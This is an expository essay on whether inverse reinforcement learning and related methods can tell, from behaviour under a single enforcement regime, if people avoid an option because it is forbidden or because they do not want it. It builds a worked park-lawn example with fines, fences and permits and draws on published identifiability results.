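# Prohibited or Unwanted: Why Behaviour Under Constant Enforcement Cannot Tell Them Apart

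## One behaviour, two explanations

Economists, psychologists and engineers often work out what people want by watching what they do. This is harder when a rule forbids one of the options. Suppose a park has a lawn between the gate and the café, a path around it, and a warden who fines anyone who walks on the grass. Every walker takes the path, day after day. A learner, meaning a system or researcher that infers what people want from what they do, has a full record of these walks and must say whether the walkers want to cross the lawn. They may want to cross but avoid it because of the fine, or they may not want to because the grass is wet or the path is pleasant, and the record would be the same in either case.

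Learners of this kind are in daily use. *How Constraints and Preferences Shape Travel Planning* (2026) describes how recommender systems infer preferences from traces such as clicks and ratings, even though constraints and preferences play distinct roles in personalisation. If a streaming service has no record of anyone in a country watching a film that is banned there, it cannot tell from that alone whether viewers would want to watch it, just as the learner at the lawn cannot tell whether people want to walk on the grass.

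### Fines and fences

The intrinsic value of crossing, *v*, is what crossing is worth to a walker compared with taking the path, apart from any rule or sanction. It can be negative, as it is for someone who hates wet shoes. The expected sanction, *c*, is the walker's perceived chance of being caught times the penalty. With a £40 fine and a perceived one-in-ten chance of meeting the warden, *c* is £4. The walker's choice depends on the net value of crossing, *v* − *c*. Everyone who values crossing at less than £4 therefore stays on the path, including people who would pay £3 to cross and people who would stay on the path even without a warden.

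This way of thinking about rules owes much to the economist Gary Becker. In *Crime and Punishment*, Becker (1974) made the number of offences a person commits depend on the probability of conviction, the punishment, and a catch-all variable that includes the person's willingness to commit an illegal act. Only convicted offenders pay, so a fine works like a price charged with some probability. Becker's formula adds the offender's utility with the fine to the utility without it, each weighted by its probability. For someone indifferent to risk, this reduces to *v* − *c*, but a walker who dislikes risk would treat an expected loss of £4 as worse than a certain loss of £4.

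The value of *c* depends on more than money. The legal scholar Yuval Feldman points out in *What Is Intrinsic Compliance Motivation?* (2025) that a fine can also bring stigma and a damaged reputation, so *c* may be quite different in two parks with the same fine. It also depends on what walkers believe, so if they think the warden is always watching, *c* is high even on the warden's day off.

An enforcement regime is the rules in force, the chance of being caught and the sanction that follows. A larger fine, a second warden or the repeal of the ban would each create a new regime. If no such change happens while the learner is watching, the whole record comes from one regime.

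A high fence in place of the warden is a hard prohibition, which removes crossing from the available options instead of making it costly. Under a fine, a keen enough walker crosses and risks paying, so a learner who knows *c* can at least conclude that *v* was below *c* for the people who stayed off the lawn. With a fence, the learner cannot draw even that weak conclusion. *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues, 2019) makes the general point that a choice reveals nothing about preferences when the choice set, the options from which a person actually chooses, holds only one option. Its statistical method therefore has to assume that people had at least two options; with a minimum of one, it has no empirical content.

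Modellers sometimes treat penalised actions as if they were impossible. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a generic model of driving that allows speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². A particular car on a particular road never exceeds 100 km/h, because of a speed limit, or 4 m/s², because of its engine. Their method treats both limits the same way, by removing the combinations of situation and action that never occur from the driver's options. This is accurate for the engine but convenient and inaccurate for the speed limit, since a driver can break the limit and pay a fine.

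### From behaviour to wants

The usual model of behaviour over time is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has states (where the walker is), actions (step onto the grass, follow the gravel), transitions, which give the probability of each next state after an action, and a reward, a number that scores each action in each state. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) also includes a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. In the forward problem, someone supplies the reward and an algorithm looks for a good policy. Before that, a modeller of the lawn must decide whether the reward for stepping onto the grass is *v* alone, with the fine represented separately, or *v* − *c*, with the fine included.

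*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes the task of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. The data consist of states, actions and next states, but never rewards. Kang's examples include a labour economist watching workers choose between job offers, a health researcher studying doctors' treatment decisions, and an engineer with recordings of expert drivers. Kang also proves that one popular form of IRL, in which people usually but not always pick the better action, is the same model that economists call dynamic discrete choice, provided both fields make matching assumptions about the noise. Limits on what behaviour can reveal in that model therefore apply to both fields. If IRL is applied to the walkers, it will return a reward function in which stepping on the grass scores badly. This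 score is correct as an account of net value, but it is a mistake to read it as *v*.

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) instead infers the constraints that a person obeys, usually with the reward taken as known. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) contrasts it with IRL in the same way. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) explains the intuition that constraints forbid highly rewarding behaviour that the expert did not choose. An ICRL learner told that walkers like short routes will infer that something keeps them off the lawn.

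But that inference depended mostly on the premise about short routes. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that various combinations of reward and constraint can explain the same demonstrations, and that ICRL algorithms assume the reward is observable in order to get a definite answer. So an IRL learner that leaves the warden out of its model infers a distaste for grass, while an ICRL learner that starts from a taste for shortcuts infers a prohibition from the same behaviour. Some researchers want to infer rewards and constraints together. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026), for example, presents a method for learning a group's shared constraints along with its members' preferences.

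A quantity is identifiable when the data, given the model, fix it uniquely. This definition assumes that the learner can collect unlimited data, so more data of the same kind cannot fix a failure of identifiability. Two explanations are observationally equivalent when they predict exactly the same data. If two such explanations imply different values of *v*, then *v* is not identifiable. For IRL, Kang states that no estimator relying on behaviour alone can distinguish two reward functions that produce the same policy and the same distribution of behaviour. Scobee and Sastry mention a trivial extreme case, in which the reward is zero everywhere and every policy is optimal. In the less trivial case of the lawn, a short proof confirms that "they want to cross and fear the fine" and "they do not want to cross" are observationally equivalent while the warden's habits stay the same.

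### What a wrong answer costs

A learner who only has to forecast tomorrow's walkers under the same warden doesn't need to decide between the two explanations, because both lead to the same forecast. The ambiguity becomes a problem in transfer, the use of what a learner inferred in one environment or regime to predict or choose in another.

In an example from Liu and colleagues, a short route earns 10 and a longer one earns 9, yet the expert always takes the longer one. A learner can explain this by inferring that some point on the short route is impassable, or that it carries a penalty of a little more than 1, say 1.5. Now suppose the longer route deteriorates until it earns only 8. A learner that inferred a barrier still predicts that the expert will take the longer route, while one that inferred a penalty predicts the short route, because 10 minus 1.5 is 8.5. This distinguishes a barrier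 from a penalty, but it doesn't settle the harder question in the lawn example, which is whether the penalty is an expected fine or a dislike of grass, a difference that starts to matter when the warden retires.

A learner that takes compliance as a sign of preference will advise, plan and allocate resources as if people do not want what the rule forbids. If the council asks whether to lift the ban, the learner will report that there is no demand for crossing the lawn. If the council has money for a new route to the café, the learner will spend it elsewhere. This harms the people who wanted to cross, and stricter enforcement makes their position worse. When fewer of them dare to step on the grass, the apparent evidence that nobody minds the rule gets stronger.

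Outside parks, this learner is likely to make its worst errors about the wants of the people with most to fear from sanctions. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) cites feminist and critical race scholars who refuse to take existing preferences at face value under structural inequality, and it lists preferences about work, care, risk, obedience and self-advocacy among those that power relations shape. These scholars go further than the lawn example by claiming that power can change what people want as well as what they do. This could happen through internalisation, in which a person comes to want to follow an enforced rule. Even if the learner measured *v* correctly today, the measurement would not show how *v* came about.

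In insurance data, a limit on choice can look like a trait of the chooser. A household may pick a low deductible on its car insurance, paying more each year to lose less in a crash, because it fears risk or because it lacks the cash to consider a high deductible. Earlier researchers had reported levels of risk aversion that looked implausibly high. When Barseghyan and colleagues stopped assuming that every household chose from the full menu, they found that low levels of risk aversion could explain the data, with at least a quarter of households effectively neutral towards risk. They needed to assume a restricted choice set to explain what more than three in four households bought. This example involves no enforcement, and the restrictions are not directly observed.

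In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) studied robots that are wrong about what a person could have done. In their example, a shopper notices only an expensive packet of peanuts with flashy packaging and buys it. The robot assumes that the shopper also considered a cheaper, fuller packet, and wrongly concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

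They then ran simulations in small grid worlds and measured regret, the reward a robot loses by acting on its mistaken inference instead of the one it would have drawn from the right choice set. The fence corresponds to a case where the best option was closed to the person but the robot thought it was open. Average regret there was 0.23. It rose to 2.06 when the robot also overlooked some of the person's actual options. In one such case, the robot inferred that a person who wanted short routes away from lava was seeking out long routes through it. Median regret was zero in every class of error, so the typical error changed no decision. The results are good evidence that a learner can end up believing the reverse of the truth, but because these were toy environments with mostly random choice sets, they can't be used to estimate reliably how often that would happen.

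A learner can also make the opposite error and treat compliance as suppressed desire, assuming that walkers have wanted to cross the grass all along. When the ban ends, the learner sends everyone that way, perhaps closing the gravel path to save on upkeep, and so urges people to do something they never wanted to do. People who liked the path lose it, as do those who had private reasons for keeping off the grass and now have to keep explaining them.

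The existence of a sanction is weak evidence for such longing. Engel (2021), in *Crime as Conditional Rule Violation*, starts from the observation that most people, most of the time, do not commit crimes, and notes that participants in experiments keep even arbitrary and costly rules to an impressive degree without enforcement. Such people are also hard to represent in the notation. A walker who stays off the grass simply because there is a rule would still be reluctant to cross it if the warden left, but not if the rule were removed. That reluctance does not belong in *v*, which leaves rules out, and does not fit comfortably in *c*, which depends on getting caught.

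### When both explanations are true

The same walker may both dislike wet grass and fear the fine. Feldman observes that people often comply for several reasons at once, that the main reason is hard to identify, and that outsiders can hardly see motives. Feldman also considers intrinsic and extrinsic motives less mutually exclusive than some researchers assume.

Ordinary observers seem to take this for granted. Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, ask the reader to imagine seeing someone in a cafeteria in an unfamiliar country carry a tray across the room to return it. Does that person like returning trays, or is there a norm? In their experiment with 200 participants in the United States, people judged that a norm made tray-returning more likely whether or not the person wanted to do it. They also judged that wanting to do it depended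 on whether the norm existed. This is evidence about how lay people explain behaviour, which may differ from what causes it, but it suggests that "rule or taste?" is too coarse a question. For a walker with both motives, the useful question is how large *v* is and whether it is above or below zero, because a walker whose *v* is below zero would stay on the path even without the warden.

There are four main views about what a learner can do. The first is that a learner cannot tell which explanation is true from behaviour under a single enforcement regime, however long it watches. The second is that it can tell by using prior structure, through a preference for simpler explanations or a comparison between people who live under the same rule. The third is that only a change in enforcement can settle the question. The fourth is that the learner doesn't need to decide, because it can often act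 well without knowing which explanation is true.

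## Why more data from one regime does not help

A learner at the lawn must find out how often people cross and work out which wants and fears would make them cross that often. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, treat these as separate problems. If every situation keeps recurring, the observed frequency of each action settles on its true probability. So they assume that the learner already knows those probabilities perfectly, and ask whether it can then work out the reward. It can't, because a whole family of rewards fits. Likewise, even perfect knowledge of how often people cross under a single enforcement regime would not let the learner work out what they want.

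### One choice, under a fine

Suppose that 2% of walkers cross the lawn in spite of the warden. The usual way to model this is the logit model, which Kang derives from a simple story. Each time walkers reach the lawn, chance adds something to the appeal of each option (they are late, their bags are heavy, they fancy the gravel), and they take whichever option then comes out ahead. If these random additions follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the chance of crossing obeys

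log [ P(cross) / P(path) ] = *v* − *c*.

Statisticians call the left-hand side the log-odds of crossing. Here *v* and *c* are in units of the noise instead of pounds, and each extra unit of *v* multiplies the odds of crossing by about 2.7. With 2% crossing, the log-odds are log(0.02/0.98), or −3.89. That gives the learner one equation with two unknowns, and many pairs satisfy it, including these:

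| Explanation | *v* | *c* | Crossing with the fine | Crossing without the fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People dislike the grass and ignore the warden | −3.89 | 0 | 2% | 2% |
| People don't mind either way and fear the fine | 0 | 3.89 | 2% | 50% |
| People want to cross and fear the fine more | 2 | 5.89 | 2% | 88% |

If the council asks what would happen without the fine, the learner will forecast 2%, 50% or 88%, depending on which row it has picked, and the record gives it no reason to pick one row over another.

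If *k* out of *n* walkers cross, the probability of the whole record is *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(*n*−*k*), where *p* = 1/(1 + e^−(*v*−*c*)). This probability is the likelihood, which statistical methods use to compare explanations, and it depends on *v* and *c* only through their difference. Adding the same number to both therefore leaves it unchanged. More walkers make the estimate of the difference more precise. The 95% confidence interval for *v* − *c* is about −3.89 ± 0.44 after 1,000 walkers and about −3.89 ± 0.014 after a million. But all three rows of the table have a difference of −3.89, so the extra data cannot distinguish between them.

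A Bayesian learner, which starts with a probability for each explanation and updates it on the evidence, does only slightly better. If it initially rates (−3.89, 0) three times as likely as (0, 3.89), it will still do so after a million walkers, because the record multiplies both probabilities by the same factor. Its estimate of *v* can improve a little because it also starts with a probability distribution for *c*. For example, if it starts with independent normal distributions for *v* and *c*, centred on 0 and 4 and each with a standard deviation of 2, a thousand walkers reduce the standard deviation of *v* to about 1.42. An infinite number would reduce it only to 1.41.

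The record does set a lower limit on *v*. An expected sanction cannot be negative, so *v* cannot be below −3.89. People who disliked crossing the grass more than that would cross less than 2% of the time even without a warden. There is no upper limit, because however much people want to cross, a large enough *c* explains why they mostly don't. The lower limit depends on the 2% who do cross. If none of 1,000 walkers crosses, the true rate could be anything from zero to about 0.3%. Then *v* − *c* is below roughly −5.8, but *v* could still take any value.

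When a fence prevents crossing, the probability of a record with no crossings is 1 for every value of *v*. The likelihood is therefore flat, and a Bayesian learner ends with the same beliefs about *v* that it started with. Two learners with opposite beliefs would come no closer to agreement, however long they watched the fence.

The argument also holds if the Gumbel distribution is replaced by any other noise of the same kind, because the chance of crossing is still an increasing function of *v* − *c*. Recording more about each walk doesn't help either. Suppose the learner also notes the weather, and finds that 2% of people cross on dry days and 0.5% on wet ones. It can conclude that rain lowers the net value of crossing by about 1.4 and, if the warden is equally vigilant in all weathers, that rain lowers *v* by 1.4. But it can still add the same number to *c* and *v* in both kinds of weather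 and fit the record just as well. The learner can find out from such details what makes crossing more or less attractive, but the overall level of *v* stays as uncertain as before.

Knowing the published fine is not enough to recover *v*. A learner that knew *c* in units of noise could add it to −3.89 to get *v*, but the fine is in pounds and is only part of *c*. Suppose the expected sanction of £4 from the earlier example were the whole of *c*, and let *s* be the number of pounds in one unit of noise. Then *v*, in pounds, is 4 − 3.89*s*. If *s* is £0.50, the typical walker would pay about £2.05 to cross, and if *s* is £2, the same walker would pay about £3.78 to avoid crossing. So a learner that knows the expected fine exactly may still not know whether people like crossing the grass. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities,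 makes the general point that rescaling a reward has no observable effect if the scale of the noise changes to match.

The proof covers only choices in which *v* and *c* matter through their difference. When people pay a friend to look out for the warden, or buy a house with its own lawn, one of the two matters without the other, so these choices give a learner a different kind of data. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes this in general terms by treating a source of data as a function from rewards to behaviour and grouping together all the rewards that the function maps to the same behaviour. A learner that relies on this source could settle on any reward in the group. More data from the same source does not change the groups, so the learner needs another source to split one up.

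### A limit in place of a fine

Many rules limit a total and put no price on any single act, as a fishing quota does, or a cap on a lorry driver's hours. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study rules of this kind with a constrained Markov decision process, which is an MDP with a budget. They describe behaviour by its occupancy measure μ, the share of time that a person spends taking each action in each state, with later times counting for less. The person chooses μ to

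maximise *r*·μ − *f*(μ), subject to Ψᵀμ ≤ *b*.

Here *r* lists the reward of every action in every state, Ψ lists how much of each allowance each action there uses, and *b* lists the allowances. *f* represents whatever keeps people from always choosing the best option. One choice for *f* is the negative entropy, which penalises predictable behaviour. With that choice and no limits, the solution has the same form as the logit rule.

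Their Proposition 3.4 turns the problem into one without limits:

RL_F(*r*) = RL_M(*r* − Ψξ*).

The left side is the best behaviour within the limits, and the right side is the best behaviour with no limits but a penalty of ξ* for each unit of allowance used. The proof uses Lagrange multipliers, a standard way to replace a limit with a penalty. It drops the limit and adds the term ξ·(*b* − Ψᵀμ) to the objective, which rewards people by ξ for each unit of allowance they leave unused. At the right value, ξ*, people choose to stay within the limit. Since ξ*·*b* is constant, what remains to maximise is (*r* − Ψξ*)·μ − *f*(μ), the objective of an ordinary MDP.

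The result requires *f* to be strictly convex, which ensures that there is a single best behaviour. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example of what goes wrong without strict convexity. A person values two actions at 0 and 1, may take the better one at most three quarters of the time, and has no *f* term. The limit then acts like a penalty of exactly 1 on the better action. This makes the two actions equally good, so the penalty alone cannot explain why the person stops at three quarters.

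With a suitable *f*, behaviour under a limit is the same as behaviour under a charge. The reward *r* corresponds to *v* and the charge Ψξ* to *c*, and an IRL learner that isn't given the limit recovers the reward minus the charge.

The main worked example has one state and two actions. Suppose the park's council replaces the fine with a permit that allows people to cross on at most three walks out of four. Taking the path is worth 0 and crossing is worth 2, in units of noise. People would cross 88% of the time without the permit, so its limit reduces crossing to exactly 75%. A learner that does not account for the permit takes the log-odds, log(0.75/0.25), and estimates that crossing is worth 1.10. The missing 0.90 is ξ*, the multiplier on the permit's limit.

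Now suppose the learner finds out about the permit and its exact terms. It can correct its mistake, but it can conclude only that crossing is worth *at least* 1.10, because people who valued crossing at 2 or 5 would also cross 75% of the time under the permit. If the council then abolished the permit, people who valued crossing at 1.10 would still cross 75% of the time, but those who valued it at 2 would cross 88% of the time, and those who valued it at 5 would cross more than 99% of the time.

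A limit is worse for the learner than a fine in this respect. A learner that knew the expected sanction in the right units could work out *v*, but knowing the terms of the permit is not enough. The learner would also need ξ*, the price at which demand just meets the limit, and nobody sets that price. Because it rises with demand, the learner would already have to know *v* to calculate it. The price is 0.90 for people who value crossing at 2 and 3.90 for people who value it at 5.

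A limit that people don't reach doesn't affect what a learner can infer. People who valued crossing at 1 would cross 73% of the time with or without such a permit, and an ordinary IRL learner would recover the 1 exactly. When people do reach the limit, a tighter one leaves more values possible. If the permit allows one crossing in fifty and people use all of it, every value from −3.89 upwards fits. If it allows one in a thousand, every value from −6.91 upwards fits. As the allowance shrinks towards zero, this lower bound falls without limit, and the permit becomes equivalent to a fence.

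Theorem 4.5 gives the general rule. A behaviour μ is optimal under the limits for exactly those rewards *r* that lie in the set

∂*f*(μ) + *U* + *C*(μ) + *E*(μ).

The first term, ∂*f*(μ), gives the reward that a learner would infer from the behaviour if there were no limits. *U* is the set of potential-shaping changes, which arise in IRL with or without rules. The cone *C*(μ) comes from the active limits, the ones that people have fully used up. It contains every sum of the active limits' cost lists Ψᵢ, with each list multiplied by a non-negative number. Adding any element of this cone to a reward that fits the behaviour produces another reward that fits equally well. With the permit, the cost list is (0, 1), so the cone contains (0, *x*) for every *x* ≥ 0, and the value of crossing can rise from 1.10 to any higher number. A second active limit normally adds another direction in which the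 reward can grow without changing behaviour.

The last term, *E*(μ), concerns actions that people never take. Lowering the reward for such an action by any amount leaves their behaviour unchanged. If *f* is the entropy term, *E*(μ) contains only zero, because people then take every action at least occasionally. With other choices of *f*, such as a squared penalty, people may never take some actions, and the theorem then covers a total ban as well. The reward for crossing can rise without limit because the ban is active, and fall without limit because nobody crosses. Any reward for crossing therefore fits the observed behaviour, just as it does behind the fence.

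Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove all this for a learner that knows the limits, the allowances, and how each action changes the state. In practice a learner often doesn't know the limits, and Liu and colleagues warn that inferring rewards and constraints together can make the ambiguity substantially worse. If people cross three times out of four and the learner doesn't know the rules, possible explanations include a value of 1.10 with no rule, a value of 2 with a permit, and a value of 2 with an expected fine of 0.90.

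In *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*, Jang, Song and Park (2023) get a single answer by deciding in advance what the reward may depend on. In one of their tasks, a simulated robot carries an object on a tray and must keep it within 15 degrees of upright. Their method lets the task reward depend only on the position of the tray and its destination. It uses that reward to explain as much of the behaviour as it can, and treats the rest as a constraint. Tilt isn't among the permitted features, so the method has to interpret an aversion to tilting as a constraint, even if the demonstrator merely disliked a wobbly tray. That interpretation may well be right for trays, but it comes from the choice of features rather than from the demonstrations.

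### What perfect data bought

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested the effect of the ambiguity in a grid of 36 cells. Two cells had a reward, and limits allowed the agent to spend only about 2% of its time in each of two rectangular areas. They gave the learner the agent's exact occupancy measure, as if from an infinite record, so sampling error did not affect the results.

In Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's grid experiment, one learner ignored the limits and could give every cell its own reward. Acting on its inferred reward lost 0.010 compared with the best achievable result while the limits stood, and 0.59 after they were lifted. A second learner could also give every cell its own reward but knew the limits. Its loss was about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ with the limits and 0.0017 without them. The theorem allows much larger errors than that, so in this grid knowing the limits helped a great deal, even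 though it didn't determine the reward. Only a learner that knew the limits and also assumed that any reward had to be on the edge of the grid had practically zero loss in both settings. These results come from one small grid, and the losses could be quite different elsewhere.

They also varied the amount of data, from 10 recorded trajectories to 10,000. The error in the learner's behaviour fell towards zero as the record grew, provided that the learner took the limits into account. This is consistent with their proof that enough trajectories make the learned behaviour nearly as good as the expert's under the same limits. However, how close the learned reward came to the true one depended heavily on the mathematical restriction they had placed on the size of the rewards. One restriction favoured rewards that are zero almost everywhere, as the true reward happened to be.

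### Potential shaping is a separate problem

The best-known ambiguity in IRL comes from potential shaping, which changes a reward without changing the optimal policy. This ambiguity arises whether or not there are rules. Potential shaping assigns a number to every state. At each step, it adds the number of the state the person leaves to the reward and subtracts the number of the state they enter. If the gate gets 5, the lawn 3, the path 8 and the café 0, walking from the gate across the lawn to the café adds (5 − 3) + (3 − 0) = 5. Taking the path adds (5 − 8) + (8 − 0) = 5. Both routes gain the same amount, so people have no reason to change their choice.

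Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the classic result about shaping in a form that also covers infinitely many states and actions. For tasks with a fixed number of steps and an entropy term, they show that two rewards lead to the same optimal behaviour exactly when they differ by shaping, apart from differences in situations that have no chance of arising. One half of the proof generalises the sum above: shaping adds the same constant to the expected return of every policy, so it cannot change which policy is best. The other half starts with two rewards that produce the same choice probabilities. Under each reward, a state has a value, which is the best total that a person can expect from there on. Attaching to each state the difference between its two values gives the shaping that turns one reward into the other.

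Cao and colleagues calculate how much of the reward remains undetermined even when the policy is known perfectly. With *n* states and *k* actions, a reward consists of *nk* numbers. The choice probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy provides only *n*(*k* − 1) independent constraints, which leaves *n* numbers free, one for each state. In a grid of 36 cells with four possible moves, the reward has 144 numbers and the policy provides 108 constraints, so 36 numbers remain free.

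Economists usually deal with shaping by fixing the reward of one action in every state, often at zero. Kang calls this a normalisation, since it doesn't restrict which preferences the model can represent. The lawn example already does this, because *v* measures the value of crossing relative to the path, whose reward is therefore zero. With shaping ruled out, the learner can recover the reward for crossing exactly. But that reward is *v* − *c*, or −3.89, so the normalisation doesn't separate the wish to cross from the fear of the fine.

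Shaping is also harmless when the council wants to know what would happen without the fine. Two versions of *v* that differ only by shaping give the same forecast for a park with no warden, as long as the layout stays the same. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* refers to the ambiguity tolerance of an application, and a forecast for repeal can tolerate shaping but not confusion between *v* and *c*. A guarantee for both new layouts and new limits would require removing both ambiguities. Cao and colleagues connect this to the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that people's decision rules are partly responses to the policy in force, so a model that fits their behaviour under one policy may fail under the next.

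A learner with this problem can appear to be approaching the truth. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that the squared error in a learner's reward parameters shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, where *n* is now the number of recorded trajectories. But Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour weight each error by how much it affects behaviour, so errors that leave behaviour unchanged get no weight. At the lawn, a learner that is wrong by δ*v* about *v* and by δ*c* about *c* has a weighted error of *p*(1 − *p*)(δ*v* − δ*c*)². If the truth is (2, 5.89) and the learner settles on (−3.89, 0), its weighted error is zero, even though it underestimates both how much people want to cross and how much they fear the fine by 5.89.

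## The view that simplicity and comparison between people can decide

After a learner has watched the lawn for years under one warden, many explanations fit its record equally well. It need not think them equally likely, because it may have had good reasons to prefer some of them before it saw any walkers, and those reasons still apply when the fit is equal. People who take this view see no need to wait for the warden to retire. They rely mainly on two ideas: simple explanations deserve more belief than contrived ones, and a rule applies to everybody while tastes differ from person to person.

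Scientists rely on prior plausibility too. As *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out, choosing between two theories that always make identical predictions does no practical harm, because either theory gives the right answers. In the lawn example, the explanations make the same predictions only while the fine is in force. Any forecast of what happens without the fine rests entirely on the prior, so the prior needs to be good.

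### Adding the rule that explains most

Scobee and Sastry start from the idea that a simple reward and a few hard constraints often describe behaviour more succinctly than a complicated reward does. Their method begins with a model of what a person could do and what the person wants. The model gives each route a probability of e^*R*/*Z*, where *R* is the route's total reward and *Z* is the sum of e^*R* over all available routes. Removing some routes makes *Z* smaller and so makes every remaining route more probable. The constraint that most raises the likelihood of the record is therefore the one that removes the routes with the highest combined probability without removing any route that someone in the record took.

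Without a limit, this procedure would ban everything that nobody happened to do, since that always gives the best fit. Scobee and Sastry limit it with a form of simplicity. Their algorithm adds one ban at a time, on a single state, action or feature, choosing the ban that improves the fit most. It stops when the next ban would improve the fit by less than a threshold. A threshold of 0.1 worked well in their simulations.

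Suppose that nobody crosses the lawn, and that someone sets the value of crossing to 2. The algorithm then predicts that 88% of walkers will cross. A ban improves the fit by log(1/0.12), or about 2.1 per walker, so the algorithm adds one. If the value is set to −3.89 instead, the algorithm predicts that only 2% will cross. A ban would improve the fit by just 0.02 per walker, so the algorithm doesn't add one. The result changes at a value of about −2.25. The algorithm can choose between "they may not" and "they don't want to" because someone has already specified what the walkers want.

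In one simulation on a 9-by-9 grid, the true rules banned a diagonal move up and to the left. After 100 demonstrations the algorithm had not found this ban, because agents heading for the bottom-right corner would hardly ever have made that move anyway. The method cannot detect a rule against something nobody wants to do, because such a rule doesn't change behaviour. It also has trouble with rules that people sometimes break. It can infer a constraint only if every demonstration respects it, so the 2% of walkers who defied the warden in the earlier example would be enough to prevent it from inferring the warden's ban.

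Scobee and Sastry also tried the method on 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle on the floor. It found the obstacle, along with three cells that were not part of it. But the reward in this test came from watching people cross the same floor without the obstacle. The corresponding data for the park would be walks from before the ban, and a learner with those would not need a tie-breaker.

Other researchers read an untried option in the opposite way. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) proposes penalising any reward that makes unobserved actions look optimal. With that penalty, a learner observing the lawn would lean towards concluding that crossing isn't worth much. Both conventions are sensible ways to pick one answer out of many, but they give opposite answers about the grass, and the walkers' behaviour doesn't favour either.

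### Limiting what people can want

A learner can also use prior structure by restricting the form of the reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show in their Proposition 4.14 when this is enough. Like their other results, it concerns limits such as the permit and a learner that already knows them. The learner insists that the reward is a weighted sum of chosen features, *r* = Φ*w*, and that the true reward has this form. Let Ξ = [*E* − γ*P*₀, Ψ] list the directions in which the reward might move without changing behaviour: the first block holds the potential-shaping changes, and Ψ holds the cost lists of the limits. If

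rank[Φ, Ξ] = rank Φ + rank Ξ,

then only one reward fits. (The proof also needs a term such as entropy in the objective.) Rank counts independent directions, so the condition says that no combination of features can imitate any combination of shaping and costs.

The permit example fails this test whatever features the learner picks. With only two options, path and lawn, the reward is a pair of numbers. Shaping can change both numbers by the same amount, in the direction (1, 1), and the permit can change only the second, in the direction (0, 1). Combinations of these two directions reach every possible pair, so they can reproduce any feature.

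Adding a meadow, where anyone may walk as often as they like, makes the options path, lawn and meadow. Shaping moves the reward along (1, 1, 1) and the permit moves it along (0, 1, 0). If the learner allows only one feature, "grass", which is (0, 1, 1), the three directions are independent, so the condition holds. If the permit allows 2% of walks to cross the lawn, and 86.3% cross the meadow and 11.7% follow the path, then grass is worth log(86.3/11.7), or about 2. The lawn is also grass, so it must be worth the same, and the permit accounts for the difference between how often people walk on the lawn and on the meadow.

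The learner's answer depends on the assumption that people like all grass equally. Suppose the lawn has a better view and is really worth 5. The permit still holds crossings to 2%, the other walks divide as before, and the learner still reports 2. The record contains no sign that the true reward is outside the class the learner allowed. Giving the lawn its own feature would guard against this error, but that feature would be (0, 1, 0), which is identical to the permit's cost list, so the condition would fail.

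In the grid experiment, the restriction to rewards on the edge meets the rank condition, and it was correct because the experimenters had put the rewards there. A learner with the same restriction but no knowledge of the limits did badly, losing 0.10 while the limits were in force and 0.29 after they were lifted. Under the limits, it did even worse than the learner that ignored them but could put rewards anywhere, presumably because it had fewer ways to mimic the missing rule. So a restriction on wants can complete what a learner knows about a rule, but it is a poor substitute for knowing the rule.

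### Short explanations and true ones

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) examine, in a very general setting, whether a more general preference for simplicity might do better than these restrictions. They divide a person into a reward *R*, which is what the person wants, and a planner *p*, which turns wants into actions and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. The learner knows the person's behaviour perfectly and must work out which pair (*p*, *R*) produced it.

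Their Theorem 1 states that every reward is compatible with every behaviour. The proof is one line long and uses a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the behaviour in question. Most people would call such a planner contrived and expect a preference for simplicity to rule it out.

It doesn't. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the pair. Any pair that reproduces the behaviour must contain enough information to generate it, so no pair can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour itself. Three absurd pairs come close to this minimum:

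- The person wants nothing and simply behaves this way.
- The person wants, at every moment, exactly what they do (a reward of 1 for the action taken and 0 for any other), and always picks the best action.
- The person wants the reverse of everything they do, and always picks the worst action.

Each of these accounts needs only a few lines of code on top of a description of the behaviour. The account a reasonable observer would give, with real wants and recognisable weaknesses, needs more. For any such account, there is also another about as short in which the person has the opposite wants and consistently acts against them. A preference for short programs therefore cannot rule out that the walkers in the park want to walk on the grass and act against that want every time.

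Two reasons count against applying this result directly to the lawn. Program length depends on the programming language, and one could design a language in which the sensible account takes a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge this and limit their argument to "reasonable" languages, a term nobody has defined precisely. More importantly, their learner allows any planner, whereas the learner at the lawn assumes the logit model, which excludes walkers who systematically act against their own wants.

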